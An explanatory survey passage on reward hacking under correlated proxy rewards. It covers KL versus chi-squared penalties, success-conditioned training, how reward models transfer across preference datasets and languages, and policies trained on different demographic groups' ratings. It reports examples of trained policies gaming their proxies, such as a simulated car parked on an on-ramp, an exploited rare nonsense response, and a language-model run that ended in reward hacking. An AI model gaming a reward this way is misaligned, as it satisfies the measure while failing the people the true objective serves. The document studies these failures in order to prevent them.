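*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking, one of several in the literature, on this pattern. It defines a correlated proxy as a stand-in reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy produces. For a chatbot, these are prompts and responses, and the base policy is the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For a developer with no target data, this is the same comparison as the negative transfer gap.

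One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is a short commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds are correlated with shorter commutes. A policy trained on speed alone parks a car on the on-ramp, so motorway traffic flows freely while everyone behind the parked car waits indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in ordinary driving contained no information about its effect.

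Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true reward. To derive it, rescale both rewards to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference policy, and call them z_S and z_T. If their correlation is c, the source reward splits into two parts:

z_S = c·z_T + u.

The remainder u has no correlation with z_T under the reference policy, and its variance is 1 − c². Now average both sides over the trained policy's responses. With G_S and G_T for the gains in source and target reward, in standard deviations,

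G_S = c·G_T + (average of u under the trained policy).

The last term is the part of the source gain that may be worthless to the target. Its size depends on how far the policy has moved, which the chi-squared divergence measures:

χ² = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²].

The average of u under the trained policy equals its covariance with π/π_ref under the reference policy. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, here √(1 − c²) and √χ². Rearranging gives

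G_T ≥ (G_S − √((1 − c²)·χ²)) / c.

If c = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the part of the source gain that doesn't help the target can be as large as √0.36 = 0.6. If the source reward rose by 0.7 standard deviations, the target reward rose by at least (0.7 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.125. If the source reward rose by only 0.5, the bound is −0.125, so the target reward may have risen, or it may have fallen by up to 0.125.

For a given χ², the source gain is at most √χ². The guarantee therefore holds only if the policy achieves more than a fraction √(1 − c²) of that maximum. This fraction is 60% at c = 0.8 and 92% at c = 0.4, so the guarantee does not cover a policy that moves a long way for a modest source gain.

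The bound is slightly loose. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case over all target rewards with the given correlation, which in the same units is

c·G_S − √(1 − c²)·√(χ² − G_S²).

This gives 0.13 instead of 0.125 in the example above, and both expressions reach zero at the same source gain. In the four-response example, the target happens to be the worst case for its correlation, so the exact expression equals the true gain at every β. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is lower, at 0.43 reward points instead of 0.56 for β = 2.

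### How quickly the guarantee runs out

Suppose a developer samples N responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest source reward. If no two responses tie, χ² = N²/(2N − 1) − 1. The table gives gains in standard deviations, assuming a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed source rewards. The last column also assumes that the two rewards are jointly normal, which makes the target gain exactly 0.8 times the source gain.

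| N | Source gain | Guaranteed target gain | Target gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 32 | 2.07 | None | 1.66 |

The guarantee no longer holds at N = 32, which is mild optimisation compared with a full training run. If the rewards were jointly normal, however, the target reward would still be increasing at that point. A correlation of 0.8 under the reference policy is therefore not enough to determine whether optimisation will increase the target reward.

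Laidlaw and colleagues show that the bound can also be useless. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a case where some policy improves both rewards but the bound is not above zero for any policy. Their cases include prompts that the base policy always answers the same way. Training can't affect the differences in reward between these prompts, but those differences still lower the overall correlation.

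A developer training a chatbot can avoid this problem by subtracting each reward's average for the prompt before computing the correlation. This changes neither the comparisons nor any policy's gain, and in those constructions it raises the correlation to 1. In general, if the correlation is still positive after this centring and rewards are bounded, some small move away from the reference policy is guaranteed to increase the target reward. That move changes each response's probability in proportion to its centred source reward, which gives the largest source gain possible for its χ² divergence from the reference.

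The developer still has to know the correlation c. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that c is at least 1 − ε if the average squared difference between the two rewards is a fraction ε of the target reward's variance. (The same algebra gives a slightly tighter bound, √(1 − ε).) But the developer needs target labels to measure that difference.

### Rare responses and the choice of penalty

The usual KL penalty and a χ² penalty differ most on responses that the reference policy almost never writes. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain nonsense response once in a million responses. Its reward is −3 under the target and 20 under the source. On all other responses the two rewards are identical and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between source and target rewards is then above 0.999.

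Training with a KL penalty at β = 1 multiplies the nonsense's probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million, before normalising. The trained policy then produces it 99.7% of the time, and the average target reward falls from 0 to about −3. Although the nonsense was too rare to affect the correlation, optimisation favours it because its 20 points of source reward exceed its KL penalty of about 14 points.

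Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives a penalty of √χ² times √(1 − c²) times the standard deviation of the source reward. For the same move, χ² is about a million and the penalty is about 23 points. With this penalty, the move no longer increases the penalised reward, and neither does a partial move in the same direction.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) compares how far KL and χ² budgets let a policy raise the probability of a response whose original probability δ is small. A fixed KL budget allows an increase to roughly 1/log(1/δ), while a fixed χ² budget allows only about √δ. With a budget of 1 and δ of one in a million, the limits are about 9.5% and 0.1%.

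*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) had already argued that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where extreme errors are relatively common, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) had made a mainly theoretical case for χ² in preference training. However, a χ² penalty also suppresses responses that are rare but excellent. If clinicians want a test that the reference policy almost never recommends, a strong χ² penalty will keep the trained policy from recommending it often, even if the reward is perfect.

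### Experiments with the two penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments: the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns, an insulin controller whose proxy gives extra weight to the cost of insulin, a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and language-model training. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for the best version and strength of each penalty. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

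| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Best KL | Best χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy made every policy much worse than the base policy. With either penalty, training improved on the base policy instead. The difference between the two penalties was small compared with the effect of adding one, except on the tomato grid, and the KL penalty did better in the pandemic simulator.

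In the four simulators, the choice of what to penalise often mattered more than the choice of divergence. The standard penalty compares the actions two policies would take in the same state. The alternative compares how often they visit each state, or each combination of state and action (the occupancy measure). In the insulin task, slightly smaller doses look harmless one at a time but eventually push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising action differences gave scores of −73.4 with KL and −74.8 with χ², both slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6. Penalising occupancy differences gave the much better scores in the table. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but they can differ for an agent that acts over many steps.

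The language-model experiment is the closest to the preference setting. It trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy on a proxy reward from a 70-million-parameter reward model, which had been trained on a public preference dataset. A separate eight-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. The policy gained 0.57 over the base policy with the χ² penalty and 0.44 with KL. Results also varied less across the χ² runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.27 for KL.

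Results for different penalty strengths show a clearer advantage.

| Coefficient | True reward with χ² | True reward with KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |

The χ² penalty beat the base policy's 16.37 at five of these coefficients, spanning a factor of 100, while the KL penalty did so at only two. The same coefficient does not give both penalties the same strength, so the width of the useful range is more informative than a comparison within a row. A wide range helps a developer who has few target labels for choosing a coefficient.

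As a further check, Laidlaw and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare responses from the trained and base policies. At the best coefficients, the median win rate was 52.8% for χ² and 51.5% for KL. The χ² runs all fell between 52.0% and 54.0%, while the KL runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because one of them ended in reward hacking.

These results probably overstate how well both penalties work, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best coefficient. Liu and colleagues raise this objection and choose their own settings by worst-case reward instead. They also found that the earlier method undertrained the network that estimates occupancy, so its policies still visited states the reference policy never reached. Training that network more thoroughly reduced these visits and improved worst-case performance. Their own method, which optimises the exact worst case, achieved even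 higher worst-case rewards, and its true reward stayed competitive. The true-reward result is more informative, because their method maximises worst-case reward.

In both papers' language-model experiments, the disagreement is between a small reward model and a large one. Much of it is probably due to errors by the small model, whose scores may be erratic on unusual text. Two groups of people are more likely to disagree about common responses, such as ordering a test, and a χ² penalty protects less against that kind of disagreement. In the four-response example, D starts with a probability of 25%, so either divergence adds only a small penalty for writing it more often.

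### Training on responses the source approves

Some developers skip the exponential update. They sample responses from the model, keep the ones that raters approve and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Russo calls this success conditioning and derives exactly how much the target objective improves when the approvals come from a proxy.

Let p_S(y) be the chance that a member of the source population approves response y, and p_T(y) the same for the target. By Bayes' rule, imitating approved responses multiplies each response's probability by p_S(y) divided by the average of p_S. For a single prompt, the target's approval rate therefore changes by

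Cov(p_S, p_T) / (average of p_S),

with everything computed under the original policy. The sign of the covariance decides between help and harm, as it did for the first step of optimisation, but here the result holds for the whole update.

Dividing by the gain from the target's own approvals gives Russo's ratio:

gain from source approvals / gain from target approvals = (CV_S / CV_T) · Corr(p_S, p_T).

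The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the approval chances divided by their average. It measures how strongly a group's approval depends on the response. In longer tasks, the same ratio applies to the immediate advantage at each decision.

This example again uses four equally likely responses, now with approval rates. The strict examiner, a different possible source, approves less often than the clinicians.

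| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 80% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Public | 80% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Strict examiner | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Clinicians approve 50% of the original policy's responses. Training on their own approvals raises this to 69%, and training on the public's approvals raises it to 60%. The gain from the public's approvals is 0.53 times the gain from the clinicians' own, which is the product of a relative CV of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.66. Training on the examiner's approvals raises the clinicians' approval rate to 80%, which is 1.58 times the gain from their own approvals. The examiner's approvals are better training data for this target than the clinicians' own because the examiner agrees closely with the clinicians and distinguishes much more sharply between responses.

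Counting only rewards above a threshold as successes can work better than using the rewards directly, but the threshold can be too high. In Russo's example, 99 of 100 actions have an average reward of 0.5 and tend to produce either very high or very low rewards, while the remaining action reliably earns about 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 favours the reliable action, which passes 92% of the time, compared with about 30% for a typical volatile one. At 0.99, the reliable action passes only 1.5% of the time and the volatile one about 6%, so training favours the volatile actions and the average reward falls.

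Repeating the procedure can also reverse the gain. Suppose the developer fine-tunes on the public's approvals, samples from the new policy, collects approvals again and continues. After k rounds, each response's probability is proportional to p_S(y)^k. KL-regularised training would produce the same policy with log p_S as the reward and β = 1/k. The clinicians' approval rate rises from 50% to 60.0% after one round and 60.4% after two. It then declines to 49% after ten rounds, lower than before training.

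## Evidence from reward models tested on other preference datasets

Researchers can measure transfer without training a policy or collecting new votes. They train a reward model on one public preference dataset, then check what percentage of another dataset's choices it predicts correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports such tests for three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. Within each group, the researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on all three. They used two eight-billion-parameter base models, one Llama and one Qwen. The tables give the percentage of choices predicted correctly, with Llama first and Qwen second.

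| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 / 71.3 | 67.8 / 65.4 | 71.5 / 75.2 |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 73.5 / 71.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7 / 63.0 | 71.3 / 69.7 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
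| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 / 72.7 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| RAIL | 70.2 / 69.6 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 |

Each column compares source-only training with target-only training. Target-only training did better in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Its average advantage was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness.

Models trained on every source dataset still beat random guessing, so a developer with no target data would gain some accuracy from any of them, but the gain can be small. In Anthropic Helpful, the longer response is preferred in 59% of pairs, so always picking the longer response would do about as well there as the models trained on HelpSteer3.

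The four exceptions all have PKU-SafeRLHF as the target. Models trained on RAIL predicted its preference labels about seven points better than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, even though RAIL has only 7,862 training pairs to PKU-SafeRLHF's 26,874. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF did about ten points worse on RAIL than models trained on RAIL. No symmetric distance between the two datasets could capture this asymmetry. It looks like the super-transfer that Hanneke and Kpotufe describe, where a source label is more useful than a target label. Either noisy labels in PKU-SafeRLHF's training pairs or a difference between its training and test pairs could explain it.

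### What a score against a weak teacher means

The paper's main scores are evidence on a different question because they come from weak-to-strong training, in which a small model teaches a larger one. The teacher, with one to two billion parameters, is trained on the correct labels for half of the source dataset. It then labels the other half with probabilities, and the eight-billion-parameter student is trained only on those labels.

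The in-distribution gain is the student's accuracy on the source dataset minus the teacher's. The out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on another dataset. The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy the student loses relative to the teacher on the source dataset.

The Qwen models with HelpSteer3 as the source show how to read these scores. The student here uses the paper's own training method, anchoring.

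| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trained on HelpSteer3 | 75.7 | 59.4 | 67.4 |
| Student, trained on the teacher's labels | 76.1 | 56.8 | 72.1 |
| Large model, trained on HelpSteer3's correct labels | 79.2 | 58.4 | 71.9 |
| Large model, trained on the test dataset's own labels | 79.2 | 71.3 | 77.4 |

The student's out-of-distribution gain over the teacher is +4.69 on UltraFeedback and −2.61 on Anthropic Helpful. The teacher also learned only from HelpSteer3, so these gains don't measure negative transfer. Compared with target-only training, the student is 5.3 points worse on UltraFeedback and 14.5 points worse on Anthropic Helpful. The negative gain on Anthropic Helpful means only that the larger student transferred less well than the smaller teacher. Weak labels can't fully explain this, since the large model also did worse than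 the teacher on that dataset when trained on the correct labels.

The net transfer score can also mislead a developer who cares only about the target. In SEAM, one of the methods tested, the strong model writes reasons for each possible choice and the weak model decides. With Llama and HelpSteer3, SEAM lost 15.67 points on the source and gained 9.95 on Anthropic Helpful, for a net score of −5.72. Yet its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful, 62.9%, was the highest of the four weak-to-strong methods.

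### Anchoring the model's representations

The researchers suspected that training on one dataset overwrites general features that the model learned in pretraining and would need elsewhere. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

preference loss + λ · (average squared distance between the two models' final-layer activations).

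The distance covers only the tokens of the two responses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method takes about 14% more training time and needs no extra computation once the model is in use.

Weak-to-strong students fell short of target-trained models by an average of 6.37 points without anchoring and 5.45 points with it. A large model trained on the source's correct labels falls short by 5.22 points, so anchoring cut the part of the shortfall due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23 but left the 5.22 points that come from changing datasets. Researchers would have to apply anchoring to models trained on correct labels to test whether it remedies differences between populations.

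Restrictions on training that use less compute gave some of the same benefit. With Llama and HelpSteer3, early stopping raised the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.46 to 3.80 points and the gain on UltraFeedback from 4.80 to 6.26. Anchoring raised them to 8.19 and 7.93.

Anchoring lowered the score in the hardest case, where the Qwen student was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The student scored 59.4% without anchoring and 56.8% with it. A penalty 100 times as strong lowered the score to 54.3%, and anchoring middle layers instead of the last one gave 55.4%. Preserved features can help a model recognise how two responses differ, but if the two datasets reward different things, those features don't indicate which response the target prefers.

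A small test suggests that these differences carry over to choosing responses. The Llama reward models had to pick the best of four UltraFeedback responses, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. Models trained on HelpSteer3 succeeded 45.2% of the time without anchoring and 48.9% with it. Models trained on UltraFeedback succeeded 53.6% of the time without anchoring and 55.5% with it.

### Changing the language

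The six datasets differ in several ways. Multiple annotators gave graded preferences for HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback's responses on several dimensions, so one annotator "population" is a language model. PKU-SafeRLHF's labels indicate which response is safer, while RAIL's cover a wider set of responsible-AI criteria. The prompts and response styles differ too, so we can't tell from the accuracy scores how much each difference matters.

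Other studies vary fewer factors at once. MultiPref varies the raters while keeping the pairs fixed, and experiments that train policies on one demographic group's ratings also vary the raters. Translation can change the language while keeping the raters and their verdicts fixed. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses English comparisons from three Reddit forums, machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. A reward model trained on the English originals predicted 57% to 68% of the choices in the translated versions, compared with 51% to 60% for the base language model. English training added about six percentage points on average across the nine combinations of forum and language. Translation errors probably reduced the measured transfer.

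Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, used reward models from one language to improve policies in another. For summarisation, they trained a separate reward model on human ratings in each of six languages. They then sampled several summaries in a second language and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Across the 30 language pairs, a larger language model preferred the selected summary to the original policy's summary 58.8% of the time. When they instead trained a new reward model on machine-translated ratings data, the selected summary was preferred 57.5% of the time.

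Sometimes a reward model from another language even beat the one from the target language, including when people judged the output. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns accidental preferences for particular words in its training language, which a policy can exploit when writing in that language but rarely triggers when writing in another. This fits the earlier analysis of optimisation, where a reward error does damage only if the policy can reach the responses it affects. The direct evidence is thin, because a simple word-count model explained 65% of the variation in rewards when the languages matched and 63% when they didn't. Different people also rated each language, so the experiment changes raters as well as language, although people probably agree more about good summaries than about good advice.

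Later work has mostly supported transfer between languages. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) used the reward implied by a policy trained on English preferences to judge responses in other languages. This reward was more accurate on average than a reward model trained on multilingual votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). The study measured accuracy against GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 pairs per language, so the result may not match what speakers of those languages prefer.

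General-purpose reward models have also improved outside English. *CroCo* (2026) reports that the recent Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B beats the original baselines on a benchmark translated into 23 languages. But transfer is uneven across languages. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models with rewards for reasoning instead of preferences, and much of the improvement carried over from one language to another. Training in the target language had a larger advantage for languages with less available text, such as Swahili and Telugu.

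### Millions of forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested transfer from a much larger source. They paired forum answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They first trained a separate seven-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On choices by Chatbot Arena users, the model trained on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, scored 62.8%, the Quora model 60.2% and the Reddit model 55.1%.

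A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics site scored 62.9% on the same test. Narrowing the prompts to one subject therefore did no measurable harm, while changing the forum lowered the score by up to 7.7 points. Forums differ in their voters, answer styles, voting habits and questions, and the comparison doesn't identify which of these differences mattered.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs. With more data, the models got steadily better at detecting deliberately flawed responses. On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, the largest model kept improving, while the smallest didn't improve on any test. No model kept improving on tests of subjective preferences, which used choices by Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4.

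One explanation is style, because the model came to rely less on length as it trained. Early in training, it correctly predicted 82% of forum choices where voters preferred the longer answer but only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed about level in the first case and rose in the second. That would lower the model's accuracy at predicting judges who like long answers. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by fitting a correction for length and formatting, which made a large difference on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 tests but little on the trained annotators' choices. Accuracy still didn't improve with more forum data after the correction, so style explains only part of the result.

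The best amount of source data also differed between benchmarks. Wang and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter reward model to choose among 256 responses to each prompt. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge picks the better output, results peaked after training on 600,000 forum pairs. On Arena-Hard, where the AI judge is also told to consider conciseness, results improved until 10 million pairs. The difference in judging instructions is a plausible cause, though the two benchmarks also use different prompts.

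In the same work, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment close to the negative transfer comparison. They fine-tuned reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without the forum training first. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena choices and how many of 22 test scores fell when the forum stage was added.

| Fine-tuning comparisons | Without forum votes | With forum votes | Scores that fell |
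|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% | 5 |
| 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% | 8 |

The forum votes helped most when there was little other data, and losses became more common as the other data grew, as the earlier calculations would predict. But the seven-billion-parameter model showed no such trend in losses, with 3, 4 and 2 scores falling across the three fine-tuning datasets. Those datasets differ in quality and labelling as well as size. Most of the tests come from populations other than the one that supplied the fine-tuning data, so "without forum votes" is not a true target-only baseline.

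### When the preferred style varies

A reward model that always favours one style will fail some users even if it recognises correct answers perfectly. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests for this with 1,097 prompts, each with four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each response also has its own version of the prompt, for which it is the best choice. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a terse, formal answer, while a request for an explanation at a workshop for teenagers calls for a longer, casual one.

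Each of the four responses is the right choice for one version of the prompt, so a reward model that always preferred the same style would be correct 25% of the time, the same as guessing. The best of 24 reward models, a prompted 235-billion-parameter language model, reached 49.27% accuracy. The best model trained specifically to output rewards, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 49.16%.

The same model scores 78.4 on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made mostly of sets of four responses in which one is correct for everyone. The gap suggests that the model recognises errors much better than it adapts to different tastes, but the two benchmarks also differ in their prompts and in how their responses were generated.

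Zhou and Li come closer to isolating style than the cross-dataset tests do, because they hold the underlying task fixed and check that all the mathematics and coding answers are correct. But language models wrote both the responses and the tailored prompts, all in English, so the test doesn't use any real population's preferences. The prompts also indicate which style the user wants. Clinicians asking ordinary questions may not mention how their tastes differ from the public's, which would give a reward model even less information about what they prefer.

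### Different reward models on the same responses

Giving several reward models the same responses also removes differences in prompts and response style. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B to generate ten responses per prompt and compared how three reward models ranked them, averaging over 300 prompts.

| Reward models | Disagreement per pair of responses | Same favourite among ten |
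|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Qwen | 40.3% | 19.7% |
| UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Llama | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| Two random rankings | 50% | 10% |

The disagreement in the first row corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.19. Light optimisation for one reward model could still raise the other's reward, but a developer who kept the response that one model scored highest out of ten would get the other model's highest-scoring response only about one time in five. Many of the ten responses were probably close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely than on pairs chosen for their contrast.

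Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different training data and annotators. But the reward models also differ in base model and size, so their rankings might differ even if they were trained on the same votes. A cleaner test would be to train the same base model on each dataset, as *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* does, and then compare how the resulting reward models rank the same new responses.

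### Mixing preference datasets

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimisation to train policies on each of five public preference datasets, keeping the base model and training settings fixed. They measured performance on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics and code.

Training on the code-only comparison dataset had very different side effects on two models. The table shows their percentage scores before and after training.

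| Benchmark | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 57.9 | 70.7 | 72.7 | 84.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 55.0 | 45.1 | 59.2 | 59.6 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 76.4 | 69.9 | 73.2 | 70.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 60.4 | 53.4 | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Both models improved by about 12 points on code. Llama lost between 6 and 10 points on the other three benchmarks, while Qwen lost almost 3 points on one and improved slightly on two. Whether training on a source harms performance outside its subject therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

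Djuhera and colleagues also built a mixture from all five datasets. They used a language model to grade the prompts and a separate reward model to check whether the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one. In four of the datasets, the chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The filtered mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and beat it on key benchmarks.

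Selecting comparisons from several sources can therefore work better than using all of the best one. But filtering by a reward model favours comparisons that match that model's preferences. If clinicians' preferences about ordering a test differ from the reward model's, the filter could discard the comparisons that record their view, and benchmarks of mathematics and code would not reveal the loss.

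## Evidence from policies trained on one group's ratings

A reward model that predicts another group's choices poorly can still produce a policy that group likes, because the policy only has to write good responses, not rank mediocre ones. Two fairly well correlated rewards can also lead to a harmful policy, as in the four-response example. Testing for harm between groups therefore requires training policies and comparing how they behave.

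In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate policies on ratings from different social groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering. Each person's five responses were drawn at random from the same pool of 1,761, so any systematic differences between the groups' ratings came from how they judged responses rather than which ones they saw.

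### Different ratings, slightly different policies

Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. If half of women called a response toxic, about 45% of men would. For emotional awareness, meaning how well a response recognises the user's feelings, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black raters had 44% higher odds than White raters. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five dimensions. Of the 70 demographic effects that Ali and colleagues estimated, seven had p-values of 0.01 or less, compared with about one expected by chance alone.

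They then used direct preference optimisation to train a policy on each group's ratings. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. They repeated this with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the outputs for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

| Ratings used for training | Behaviour scored | Difference, pooled over seven models |
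|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female instead of male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The 0.049 difference between training on liberal and conservative raters means about five more emotionally aware responses in every hundred. That is more than half the 0.083 gain over the untrained models from training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings. For toxicity, the difference between training on women's and men's ratings was only about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction from training on everyone's ratings.

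All three differences are statistically significant, but the seven base models learned from the same ratings, so a quirk of the people recruited would affect all seven. The survey had only 138 Black participants, who supplied 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Training on two random groups of 138 White raters would show how large a difference chance can produce.

Conservative and Black raters found the responses more emotionally aware, yet policies trained on their ratings scored lower. Generous rating alone can't explain this, because Ali and colleagues turned ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response as the winner. Adding the same amount to every rating would not change the winners.

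One possible explanation is that generous raters give top marks to many responses and so distinguish less often between good and acceptable ones. Liberals' ratings might then be better training data even for a policy meant for conservatives, just as the strict examiner's approvals were better than the clinicians' own. Another is that conservatives value different responses, and GPT-4o-mini's judgments of emotional awareness happen to match the liberals'. In that case, conservatives might prefer the policy that scored lower.

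The scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but they did not compare its scores with each group's own judgments. The experiment is good evidence that a group's ratings affect the policy trained on them. It doesn't establish whether training on one group's ratings harmed another group, because no member of either group judged the results.

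### What spilled over to other behaviour

Policies trained on different groups' ratings differed significantly only on the dimension the groups had rated. The policies trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.86), and the policies trained on different groups' emotional-awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity (p = 0.50 for politics and 0.88 for ethnicity).

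Training on ratings of one quality also improved the other. Training on toxicity ratings from the whole sample raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as the 0.083 from training on emotional-awareness ratings. Training on emotional-awareness ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.146. The groups probably agreed on much of what makes a response both kind and inoffensive, and any policy trained on their ratings would learn what they agreed on.

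The choice of group had no consistent effect on general knowledge either. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the liberal-trained policy did better with four of the base models and the conservative-trained policy with three. The average difference was 0.1 percentage points.

### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

Most responses had several raters, about three on average, and roughly 85% of them received differing toxicity ratings. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling these disagreements.

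| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Part of the advantage could come from training on about three times as many ratings. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves one rating per response, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

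A more likely reason is that majority voting discards information when few people use a five-point scale. If three people each picked a rating at random, all three ratings would differ 48% of the time. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating. Requiring unanimity left only about 260 of the 1,761 responses, so its poor result is partly due to a lack of data.

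The result gives developers who pool two populations a reason to keep individual votes instead of only each pair's majority label. It doesn't show that the smaller population gets what it wants, because a single reward fitted to every vote is still an average, and the measured outcome was again GPT-4o-mini's toxicity score.

### When the responses hide the disagreement

Ratings can teach a policy what a group wants only if the rated responses differ on what that group cares about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that responses often don't differ in this way. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and picked one of four responses to each. For most prompts, the researchers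 had chosen responses that differed on either traditional versus secular values or survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

People's choices varied widely within every country, but the responses of 21 language models to the same prompts did not. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues then sampled four responses at a time from a model, as developers do when collecting preferences. On average, only 15% of these sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained one that emphasised security.

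People who want traditional answers would therefore be able to choose one in only about 150 of every thousand votes. The researchers raised that share from about 15% to 60%, and the share for security to 53%, by asking one model to write four responses together that represented diverse values.

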